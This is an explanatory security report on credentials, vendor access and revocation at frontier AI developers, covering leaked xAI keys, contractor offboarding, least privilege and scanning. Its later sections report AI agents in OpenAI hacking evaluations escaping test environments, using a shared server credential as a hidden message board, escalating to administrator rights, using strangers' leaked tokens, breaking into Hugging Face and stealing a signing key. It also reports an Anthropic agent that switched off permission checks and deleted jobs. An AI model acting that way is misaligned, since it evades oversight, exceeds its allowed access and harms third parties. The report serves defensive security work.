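# Credentials, vendor access and revocation as security weak points at frontier AI developers

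## What a credential opens at an AI company

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable AI models. Like other software companies, they protect their valuable files and services with access controls, which are programs that accept some requests and refuse others. A credential is anything those controls accept as proof of who or what is requesting access, such as a password, key or token. Someone with a working credential can log in without finding a flaw in the software.

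Exposed credentials put theft within reach of attackers who have few other ways to carry it out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, drew on 20 experts who judged how feasible various ways of stealing an AI company's research methods would be for five classes of attacker. The weakest class is roughly one person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. Exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems and risks from former employees were all rated feasible routes even for this class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side. The ratings are expert judgments built up from yes-or-no answers, and they do not measure how often such thefts happen.

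### The assets, and who has to reach them

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, they need only computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. The developer cannot monitor or restrict how they use the model.

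RAND distinguishes five settings in which model weights need protection: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, service to the public, and installation at another organization that runs the model independently. Engineers, researchers, the cloud suppliers that own many of the machines, and the software that serves customers therefore all work close to the weights. Few of them need to copy the weights, because most work requires only the model's answers, which a restricted interface can supply. The weights also run to terabytes, so a bulk copy is easier to notice than the theft of a document.

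Before releasing a model, a developer may run it on its own servers and let selected outsiders send it prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A credential for the API lets its holder use the model but doesn't provide a copy, so when the company revokes access, the outsider keeps only the answers. This access can still matter a good deal because some outsiders get versions with weaker protections than the public product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes organizations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

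People with some access to a company's models can also far outnumber its employees. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people could reach Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where workers converse with models and rate their answers. Outside vendors vetted these workers. In 2026, a few contractors at such vendors obtained an API key and used Claude Mythos Preview outside their assigned work.

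Access to research code and methods is harder to restrict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method can therefore help whoever obtains it with every model they train afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Some methods can be described in a few sentences. They are found in code repositories, design documents, chat channels and people's memories, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with them. Outside reviewers also see some of this material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received non-public documents from Anthropic when it wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

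AI agents now need access to the code too. In these programs, a model carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) gives the scale in its headline and reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. An agent that writes code for a company must be able to read and change the company's repositories, so it holds credentials as an engineer does.

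A credential can also open training data and evaluation systems. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so, as RAND points out, they have less exclusive control over it than over model weights. The data worth stealing is what a company commissions from labelling firms, which necessarily handle it. Evaluation systems consist of test questions, answer keys and the machines on which models are tested. Research staff and the models being tested use these systems, and outside evaluators may too.

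### Who is asking, and what they may do

Access control combines authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, with authorization, which determines what that person or program may do. When a researcher signs in correctly, she has passed authentication. Authorization then determines whether she may download the weights of an unreleased model or only send it prompts. A credential's scope is the set of systems and actions it opens. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access needed for its task.

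The rule that people should have only the access their work requires is uncontroversial, and RAND places it in the lowest of its five security levels. Applying it more finely puts a greater burden on staff. In the parallel scheme of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the second level ties permissions to a person's job role, with little burden on daily work. The third level, meant to withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, grants privileged access only while a task requires it, and they expect staff to notice the constraints.

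AI agents complicate authorization in a way that ordinary accounts do not. A coding assistant with access to a whole codebase may show an employee material from a project that the employee has no right to open. This can happen even when both have authenticated properly, because the assistant has wider access than the employee. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among the field's priorities. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and so has a commercial interest in the ranking.

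### What a copied credential is worth

Credentials differ most in what a thief can do with a copy.

**Passwords with a second factor.** Anyone who copies a password can use it, unless the login also requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone or the touch of a small hardware key. A fake login page can still collect a phone code and pass it on within seconds, and a tired user may approve a login prompt that someone else triggered. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017, last revised May 2026), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' techniques, therefore recommends training users to accept only valid prompts. Hardware keys resist fake login pages because their response works only for the genuine site's address. RAND asks for them, from its second security level up, wherever staff interact with sensitive systems.

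**Session cookies.** After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a small token, called a session cookie, so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. The cookie is normally a bearer token, which means it works for anyone who holds it. Someone who copies it doesn't need the password or the second factor, because the user has already supplied both. The copy works until the session expires or the site ends it.

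An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request. It is usually a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it from anywhere unless the company limits it to certain network addresses. No person is present to supply a second factor, and many keys have no expiry date.

An **OAuth grant** uses the OAuth standard to let one application act on a user's account in another without receiving the password, as when a note-taking service gets permission to read a company's calendars. The application receives a short-lived token and often a longer-lived one that it can use to obtain replacements. Anyone who copies the short-lived token can normally use it until it expires. Using the longer-lived token may also require a secret belonging to the application, but an intruder on the application's servers may find that secret alongside the tokens of many customers. Changing the user's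 password may not revoke the grant.

A **service account** is a machine identity, an account used by software such as a script or an AI agent rather than by a person. It has its own keys or tokens, and anyone who copies one can act with all of that software's permissions. Because the account has no human user, there is no user to notice an unexpected login.

A **signing key** is the secret a system uses to issue tokens. Other systems accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever copies the key can make new valid tokens, potentially in the name of any user the system serves. Changing passwords does not prevent this; the company has to replace the key. RAND classifies access to such secrets as an attack on the access control system, separate from the theft of individual credentials.

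### One contractor's credentials, from issue to revocation

Suppose a data-labelling firm assigns a contractor, Ines, to spend thirteen weeks writing test questions for an unreleased model. The AI developer gives her a login to its evaluation platform, protected by a password and a phone code, and an API key that lets her script send the questions to the model.

Problems can start when the credentials are issued. Vetting of contractors may be weak, since the developer may know Ines only as a name on the firm's list and rely on the firm to have checked her. If the firm's whole team shares one login for convenience, nobody can later tell her requests from her colleagues'.

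A contractor's task might need only one model and one folder of questions. If no contractor role exists yet, an administrator might copy the settings of an employee's account, which gives the contractor a key that opens every model on the server. The key's scope is too broad, even if the project runs smoothly and nothing bad happens.

Ines then pastes the key into her script, and later uploads the script to a public code site to show a friend how it works. Keys at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also leaked through public code. From their second level up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out API keys in code that runs on users' machines, and MITRE ATT&CK warns against credentials in published repositories. A second copy of the key may be stored in the vendor environment, a computer system run by or for an outside company, which that company's staff use to work for the AI developer. If an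 intruder breaks in there, the key leaks through no fault of Ines's.

While her credentials are active, she can also use her access for purposes other than the one the developer granted it for. She might ask the model for help with a private job, or run a request for a curious colleague.

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. It limits the damage from leaks that nobody has noticed. It also breaks every program that still uses the old credential, so a team with a deadline may create the new one and leave the old one active, which results in two working credentials where there was one.

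Offboarding, the process of ending a person's or vendor's access when their work ends, comes at the end of week thirteen. Its central step is revocation, which makes access stop working before it would have expired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place structured offboarding at their second level, but they write about departing employees. Ines was never an employee of the developer, so it may learn that she has left only if the labelling firm tells it. Even then, an administrator who closes her login may overlook the API key if the system lists it under the project instead of her name. An overlooked key becomes a stale credential, one that still works although the reason for issuing it has ended.

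The exposure window is the time from when a credential leaks to when it stops working. If Ines uploaded her script at the end of week two and the developer cancels the key at the end of week thirteen, the window is eleven weeks. The window stays open if the developer forgets to cancel the key.

### Four situations that look alike in a log

Ines's credentials could have failed in four ways, each with its own remedy.

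| Situation | In Ines's case | What is wrong | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credential | A stranger finds her key in the public script | The holder | Revoke it at once and look for misuse |
| Stale credential | Her key still works in week twenty | The time | Revoke it and repair the offboarding |
| Over-broad credential | Her key opens every model | The scope | Narrow it; revoking it would stop honest work |
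| Valid credential misused by its holder | She uses the model for a private job | The purpose | Watch what users do and limit what each can reach |

These situations can overlap. A forgotten key that sits in a public script and gives access to every model is leaked, stale and over-broad at once. Misuse by the rightful holder differs somewhat, because a second factor doesn't prevent it and revocation comes only after someone has noticed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such misuse in their definition of theft. Under that definition, an insider with legitimate access who passes methods to an unauthorized party acts without authorization, regardless of what the login system permitted.

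A login record normally holds the name of the account or key, the time, the network address and the result. In all four situations the result is a success, because the credential is genuine and the request falls within its scope. Telling the situations apart requires information that the login record doesn't contain. The end date of Ines's contract is in the labelling firm's files, and her manager knows which models the project needs. The purpose of a given request may not be recorded anywhere.

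Defenders therefore look for unusual behavior. MITRE ATT&CK lists logins at odd times, logins from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available, and service accounts that log in interactively, as a person would. These signs work best against a stranger with a leaked credential, though even he can make himself harder to detect by using no malware. If he uses the inactive account of someone who has left, its owner isn't there to notice anything odd. A key that grants too much access causes no unusual login until somebody uses the extra access. Ines, misusing her own access, logs in from her usual laptop at her usual hour, and in her first week defenders have no record of her habits to compare her logins with.

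A company sometimes has no log to examine. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of Anthropic's own disclosures, describes a case in which the company did not log an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. The company believes the agent was trying to remove only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

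## Leaked keys that keep working

A key usually leaks because somebody wrote it into a file and then shared the file. The quickest way to give a program its key is to paste it into the code or a settings file beside the code. The key then often ends up on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Each project on GitHub is kept in a repository, which preserves every saved change, called a commit.

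If a developer commits a key to a repository and later deletes it, anyone who can read the repository can still find the key in the earlier version. Deleting the whole repository doesn't delete any forks, which are copies other users have made of the project and its history. Neither deletion disables the key, because the service that issued it checks each request against its own record of valid keys. The key works until it expires or someone cancels it with that service.

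### Where else keys turn up

Researchers often work in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. The *Exposure Report*, a November 2025 study by the cloud security company Wiz, found keys in notebooks and settings files belonging to LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents.

Keys also leak through container images. An image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so if a key is included by mistake, every copy contains it. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly report from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes a search of code servers and image stores that their owners had left open to the internet. Researchers found 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 worked. Roughly 18% of the image stores went offline within weeks, but in several cases their credentials still worked afterwards.

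People also paste keys into chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira, often while fixing something urgent. Of the internal leaks GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% happened entirely outside code, so a company that scans only its repositories would miss them. Only 4% appeared both in code and in such tools.

Keys on web pages end up in public datasets. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* cites the discovery of 11,908 secrets in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use to train language models. Nobody can remove keys from copies of a dataset that others have already downloaded, so the only remedy is to revoke the keys.

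AI tools have added new ways for keys to leak. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and its popular setup guides often include instructions to put a key directly in a settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when the company tested them. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, can hold a key in their plain-language instructions or print it into the text that the model reads. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), existing scanners do not cover these channels.

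### The two xAI keys

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's automated system found an xAI API key in a settings file that someone had just committed to a public repository, and it emailed the committer. GitGuardian later acknowledged that nobody there followed up, even though the committer's address ended in x.ai, a sign that the key might belong to a company rather than a hobbyist. The email was one of hundreds that the system sent to developers at the same time.

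About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys publicized the leak on LinkedIn and tagged GitGuardian. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site that covers computer crime, reported that GitGuardian then alerted xAI's security team directly on 30 April. The key still worked then, 59 days after the first email. According to GitGuardian's disclosure post, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Krebs on xAI*, xAI's main website had no security.txt, a standard file that tells outsiders where to report security problems. xAI asked GitGuardian to file the report through its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub.

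So the alert went to one employee and didn't reach the people who could cancel the key. GitGuardian's free service emails the author of a commit, and it sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. The author may never read the email, or may delete the file without telling the employer's security team. xAI had issued the key and could have cancelled it on its own servers at any time during those two months.

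The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, meaning models that xAI had trained further for a particular purpose. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, the company's chatbot. One model's name referred to SpaceX, and GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said some of the models appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. Anyone with the key could send these models questions. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, suggested that an attacker might also try to plant code in the supply chain, which goes well beyond what the researchers showed the key could do. Caturegli saw no indication that the key gave access to government or user data, though he thought the models might reveal details of the proprietary data used to train them.

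Nobody has publicly reported misuse of the key. Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in the company's catalog of cloud incidents, lists the impact as responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately so its owner can fix it. That is weak evidence that no one else used the key, because xAI would have the usage logs and did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

The second leak came a little over four months after the first. On 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), committed a script called agent.py that contained another xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, including a version of Grok 4 created four days earlier. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before he joined the government. GitGuardian flagged the leak, Caturegli emailed Elez,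 and the repository came down soon afterwards. This time the warning reached the right person almost at once, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its report on 14 July. That report also describes the first leaker as a DOGE employee, but KrebsOnSecurity's May article says he was a member of xAI's technical staff, which fits his x.ai email address.

This failure also happens outside young AI companies. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks, had kept credentials to highly privileged cloud accounts in a public repository. Caturegli tested these keys too (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). According to devtake, a secondary source, the exposure lasted six months, and the keys worked for another 48 hours after the agency took the repository offline.

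### How common such leaks are

Wiz's study comes closest to measuring the problem at AI companies. It covered the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms that includes Anthropic, except for the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz found verified secrets from 65% of the firms it covered. It searched more thoroughly than a routine scan would, checking full histories, deleted forks, the logs of automated jobs, and the personal repositories of people it had identified as employees or contributors. One company with no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub still had a leak.

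The 65% figure counts companies, so a firm that leaked one trivial key counts as much as one that leaked a disastrous key. In one serious case, a Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a company Wiz does not name. Developers store and share models on Hugging Face, and exposed user tokens for the platform can carry very wide permissions. Keys belonging to employees of the same company exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz names only a few of the firms, so its figure does not show which frontier developers had leaks. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never arrived or went unanswered.

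GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets across public GitHub in 2025, up 34% on the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. Its software looks for the known formats of particular services and uses machine learning to judge strings that have no fixed format. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's 2024 count a vendor measurement, not a census. The total depends on what the detectors recognize and how the company handles duplicates, and a detection does not show that a key was live or that anyone exploited it.

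A retest is more informative about how long leaked keys keep working. GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Its summary that "64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid" is broader than this result, because the retest excluded secrets that had already stopped working when GitGuardian first checked. Even so, the decline is very slow. Fewer than one in ten of the keys that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the next year.

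GitGuardian says leaked keys keep working because they are hard to replace once teams have copied them into build systems, container images and suppliers' settings. This is plausible, though GitGuardian sells products meant to solve that problem. Public GitHub also holds many student projects and abandoned experiments, so the share of leaked keys that still work could be far lower at a frontier developer, but none of these studies measures it.

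*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), an academic study not tied to a commercial product, supports the same conclusion. The researchers examined the landing pages of about ten million websites as a browser would load them in September 2025. They tested candidate keys for 14 services with harmless requests and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 for OpenAI. Websites used the OpenAI keys to call the company's models, and the keys gave no access to its internal systems. Archived copies of the pages showed that the keys had been visible for 12 months on average. After the researchers notified the owners, about half of the exposed credentials were gone within two weeks. That response was much better than the retest would suggest, perhaps because the researchers told these owners specifically what was wrong and then sent a reminder.

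AI coding tools may have raised the rate of leaks for a while. GitGuardian reports that commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, against 1.5% across GitHub. The 3.2% average is slightly above even its highest monthly figure, 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, so the two do not quite fit. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for commits by people alone. The December figure is more relevant for developers whose agents now write most of their code.

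### How soon a stranger tries a leaked key

Researchers study leaked keys by leaking some on purpose and recording every use. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a live key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in each of 75 throwaway repositories, then made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest use came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, 38 of them after the repository had gone private again.

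Most of those visitors did very little. One operation accounted for 126 of the 139 uses, and it only checked repeatedly whether the keys worked. Only one visitor went further, listing the machines and databases in the account. Based on Codatus's breakdown, outsiders used at most 42 of the 75 keys. Codatus is developing a paid service that warns customers when a repository becomes public.

Cabra describes a similar test by Entro, a security company where he directs product marketing. Entro leaked AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Strangers first tried the keys after an average of 17 minutes, and after nine in the fastest case. Some then listed the AI models available in the account and tried hundreds of times to run them, but Entro had blocked this in advance. Older tests recorded shorter times. Comparitech published *AWS credentials found on Github and abused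 within 1 minute* in October 2020, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a test by the firm Cybenari in which someone used a token from GitHub within 127 seconds.

Real intruders can move just as quickly once they have access. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an attack, analyzed by the security company Sysdig, in which an intruder went from exposed keys to administrator rights in under ten minutes and then used the victim's AI models and computing hardware.

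All of these keys were for cloud services, mostly AWS. Attackers know the AWS key format and can easily make money from the access. A key to one company's unreleased models is rarer, and an automated harvester may not recognize it. It would therefore be wrong to assume that someone had tried the first xAI key on 2 March, within eight minutes of the leak, but a company would be equally unwise to count on having two months before someone tries a leaked key.

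### Counting the keys that are live

The number of leaked keys that work at any given moment depends on how often keys leak and how long each one survives:

live leaked keys = leaks per month × average exposure window in months

By a standard result about queues, the average number of live leaked keys equals the rate at which keys leak times the average time taken to cancel one, once both have been steady for a while. A company that leaks ten keys a month and takes two months on average to cancel each one has 20 live leaked keys on a typical day. If it takes a day on average, it has about 0.3, so on most days there are none.

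| Leaks per month | Average exposure window | Live leaked keys on a typical day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 months | 20 |
| 5 | 2 months | 10 |
| 10 | 1 day | about 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 hour | about 0.01 |

If leaked keys worked for a day instead of two months, the total time they are exposed would fall by a factor of 60. Halving the number of leaks would only halve that total, and would take a great deal of training and scanning.

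A few forgotten keys can account for most of the average window. Suppose the company cancels nine of its ten monthly leaked keys within a day and forgets the tenth for two years. The average window is then about 2.4 months, and about 24 leaked keys are live on a typical day, nearly all of them forgotten ones. The median time to revocation would be no more than a day, so a security team that reported only the median would look excellent. If some keys are never cancelled and never expire, the number of live leaked keys keeps growing.

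For the same reason, the 12-month figure from Demir and colleagues needs adjusting before it goes into the formula. They looked only at keys that still worked, and such a snapshot catches long-lived leaks more often than short ones. But each key also kept working for some time after they looked, so its full window was longer than the part they observed.

The formula counts keys but doesn't measure damage. In Codatus' test, the first visitor took six minutes to arrive, so a one-day window before revocation would still give a stranger nearly 24 hours with an AWS key. Fast revocation therefore cannot make up for a key that grants too much access.

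### Controls, and what each one misses

Scanning before publication is meant to prevent the leak itself. A program on the developer's computer or GitHub's servers checks each change and blocks it if it contains something that looks like a key. GitHub calls its version push protection. The software is cheap, and some of it is free, but people have to deal with the false alarms, and a developer who gets too many will learn to bypass them. When Demir and colleagues ran a widely used open-source scanner, its broad pattern for GitHub tokens matched 1.9 million strings, of which 119 worked.

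Scanners also miss new kinds of key. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and cites them as an example of the delay before protection covers a new provider. Scanning source code also misses keys that are added later. Of the website keys that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, 62% appeared only in the packaged files that go live. Both xAI keys leaked from individuals' repositories, which a scan of the company's own projects would not have covered. Wiz recommends treating employees' accounts as part of what a company must defend. The drawback is that the employer then monitors what its staff publish in their own time.

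When a key leaks despite precautions, its issuer can cancel it automatically. GitHub scans public repositories and reports recognizable keys to the services that issued them, which can then disable the keys without waiting for the owner. In a joint study, GitGuardian and Google found leaked private keys that could be used to impersonate secure websites, and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations. Fewer than 10% replied. The researchers then contacted the authorities that issue website certificates, which revoked all the affected certificates.

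Issuers hesitate to cancel leaked keys because doing so may take down a paying customer's service without warning. As a compromise, AWS attaches a quarantine policy that removes the key's dangerous permissions and leaves the rest. This took between 4.5 and 9 hours in Codatus' test but only minutes in an earlier test described in FAUN.dev's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, so customers cannot count on a particular speed. The method also fails when the issuer doesn't know about the leak, as with a key in a private chat channel.

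An AI developer is unusually well placed to deal with leaked keys to its own models, because it issues them. It can give the keys a distinctive format, register that format with GitHub and the makers of scanners, and cancel any key that turns up in public. If the key belongs to one of its own employees, it doesn't need a customer's permission to cancel it. Wiz found that too many AI companies leak keys to their own products, and urged them to make sure scanners can detect those keys.

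Short-lived credentials stop working soon after a leak, even if nobody notices it. A program that uses them stores no permanent key. When it starts, it contacts an identity service, which checks evidence about the program, such as which machine it runs on and which account started it. The service then issues a credential that expires soon, perhaps after an hour, and the program requests a new one before then. SPIFFE is an open standard for this kind of identity, and SPIRE is free software that implements it. The large cloud companies offer their own versions, and Sysdig recommends AWS's version in place of permanent keys.

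If a credential lasts only an hour, a copy in an old commit or a container image is useless by the time most people could find it, though even an hour is long compared with the times in the honeypot tests. Switching to short-lived credentials can take a lot of work, since engineers have to change every program that now reads a key from a file, and some outside services accept only permanent keys. The whole company also comes to depend on the identity service, whose signing key needs especially close protection. If the service fails, programs can no longer renew their access. Short lifetimes don't help much against an intruder who is already on the machine, because the intruder can request a new credential whenever the program could.

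Defenders can also plant decoy keys to detect intruders. Rapid7 (2016) describes the method for AWS. The defender creates a valid key with no permissions, leaves it where an intruder would look, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. Legitimate programs have no reason to use the key, so an alarm almost certainly means that someone has read files they should not have. The keys cost almost nothing, but someone has to record where each one is and respond to alarms.

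The usefulness of a decoy key depends on where it is placed. In a public repository, it would set off an alarm within minutes, as Codatus found, and the defender would learn only that people harvest keys there. In a private repository or on an internal server, the same alarm would suggest that an intruder had got in. Atlassian, which makes project management software, built a tool for tracking decoys and suggests leaving some with outside suppliers, so that an alarm shows which supplier has had a break-in. An intruder who takes the real key and ignores the decoy beside it sets off no alarm, and the real key works until somebody revokes it.

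## Credentials and permissions that open too much

Least privilege limits the damage from a leaked key even before somebody notices the leak and revokes the key, because a key scoped to one task opens little else.

A token that opens only one repository is still too broad if it lets a program change code that the program only needs to read. Access can also last too long, as when an engineer needs a folder for one afternoon but keeps access to it for years. Administrators can look for excess permissions by comparing what a credential allows with what its holder has done over the past few months, then remove the unused ones. This occasionally breaks infrequent tasks, such as restoring a backup, which may come up only once a year.

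### One credential, many users

Teams share credentials because it saves work. An administrator sets up one account and copies its key into every program that needs it, instead of managing each program's access separately.

Suppose three programs use the same file store. One reads files, one adds test results and one deletes old files. If they share a credential, it has to allow all three actions, so the program that only needs to read files can also delete all of them. Adding a fourth program may widen the credential's permissions but won't narrow them.

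Sharing a credential also removes attribution, the ability to tell who did what. The store's log records which credential made each request, so if a file disappears, investigators have to work out from other records which program deleted it. They may also hesitate to revoke the credential, because that would stop all three programs, including the two that did nothing wrong.

A shared credential is more likely to leak as well, since every holder keeps a copy. If each of *n* holders has the same independent chance *p* of leaking its copy in a given month, the chance of at least one leak is:

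1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 programs share one credential and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Separate credentials would leak just as often in total, but each leak would expose only one program's access, and the company could cancel that credential without disturbing the other 999 programs. Real leaks are not fully independent, because a single faulty template can publish many credentials at once.

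### The package-server credential at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. More than once between May and July, the models escaped their test environments by exploiting flaws in the surrounding software. Much of what they did next relied on valid credentials, and OpenAI's August technical report gives enough detail to trace each one.

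OpenAI let its agents install software from an internal package server, which stores programs and code libraries. Many research workloads (separate training or testing runs) used the same credential for this server. OpenAI calls it a reader credential in its timeline, but it also let agents leave files on the server, which installing software does not require. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a software flaw.

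On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential, then created two administrator accounts of their own. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to a particular hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Tracing it to a single agent would have required other records, because so many agents logged in to the server with the same credential.

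The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. While investigating on 5 July, OpenAI found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it had also removed the shared credential from new research workloads. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, lists the revocation and the rebuilt server under 8 July. According to the technical report, the rebuilt server was online early on 6 July, so the public account probably lists what OpenAI had finished by 8 July.

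OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and within a day or so agents had a new message board. This time they used requests that required no login. On 9 July the server also issued year-long access tokens to agents that had not identified themselves. Those agents then tried to gain administrator rights, but failed. Anonymous access has the same faults as a shared credential, but worse. Everyone who can reach the server has it, the log does not show who used it, and there is no credential to revoke.

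### Tokens that strangers had left in public

The agents also used credentials belonging to people with no connection to the tests. On 13 May, in an experiment that allowed some internet access, an agent searching for a missing file used a Hugging Face user token that somebody had exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July break-in.

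On 10 July an agent found 14 more leaked Hugging Face user tokens in one public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the message board, where they were available to agents working on other tasks. Read-only tokens would not have let an agent publish anything through their owners' accounts.

Hugging Face issued these tokens and hosted the dataset that exposed them, so in principle it could have cancelled them before any agent found them. But OpenAI says an agent "reconstructed" the tokens, which suggests that the dataset did not contain them in their usual form. A scanner that looks for the standard format could have missed them.

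Services other than Hugging Face were also involved. On 9 July, agents found leaked credentials in an archive of a text-sharing site. The credentials were for an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents used the account until 13 July to store files, including more credentials. GitGuardian cites a late July update in which OpenAI counted exposed credentials for four accounts at four public services. Agents used two of the accounts to relay traffic or store data and only read from the other two.

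### From one Hugging Face credential to the next

On 11 July agents obtained credentials used by Hugging Face's data-processing servers and posted some of them on the message board. Over the next two days they used these credentials to collect keys to Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys for outside services. They used a key to the company's private network to register an outside machine as part of it, which got them past the network protections around the source code.

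*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze of a detailed report that Hugging Face released on 27 July, describes a connector shared by several internal clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. A setup error had placed the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights, so anyone who held its credential could control all of those clusters.

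noze argues that this mistake was worth more to the intruder at that moment than every previously unknown software flaw in the chain. That is hard to accept as a general ranking, because the agents would not have reached the connector's credential without exploiting flaws first. But had the connector's rights covered one cluster, stealing its credential would have opened one cluster.

In the same break-in, a narrowly scoped credential contained one agent but did not stop the intrusion. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, obtained a temporary credential belonging to a single Hugging Face server. It could read information about that server and the program on it, but when it tried to list more of the cluster and read the secrets stored there, the system denied it access. Agents running the other model, an internal research model, got further from a similar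 starting point by other means.

The two companies' accounts agree on the main events and differ on some details.

| Point | OpenAI | Hugging Face, mostly as summarized by noze |
|---|---|---|
| How it began | Agents found 14 exposed user tokens, then exploited flaws in the platform | A malicious dataset exploited flaws in data processing |
| The shared connector | Administrator-level access, but read-only and for listing what was there | Full administrator rights on several clusters |
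| Source code | Agents changed a private repository and proposed a code change, which was closed without being merged | Agents had write access, but a review found no unauthorized changes |
| Private data | Dataset rows and archives, including a file from a user's account | Five datasets of test solutions; no customer or partner data affected |

Some of the differences between the accounts may reflect what each company could see. Hugging Face would have seen the malicious dataset first, while OpenAI could read its agents' records from before the upload. OpenAI says the branch holding the change was deleted, so the accounts of the source code are also compatible if the review considered only what remained. The disagreement about the connector is harder to reconcile because it concerns how much one stolen credential allowed. Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described.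 OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to check its key findings, and noze notes that no independent forensic account had confirmed Hugging Face's version.

### The signing key and the two rotated credentials

On 13 July agents exploited another flaw in OpenAI's rebuilt package server and copied its signing key. They used the key to make an administrator token, which the server accepted.

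On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key material that earlier agents had left, along with code for making tokens, in a part of the server's storage that was readable without a login. They made a new administrator token and regained control of the server. OpenAI's revocation of 5 July could not have prevented this, because the key was stolen eight days later. OpenAI had not replaced the key because it had not yet discovered the theft. Also on 19 July, agents used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets in the service where OpenAI kept them, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

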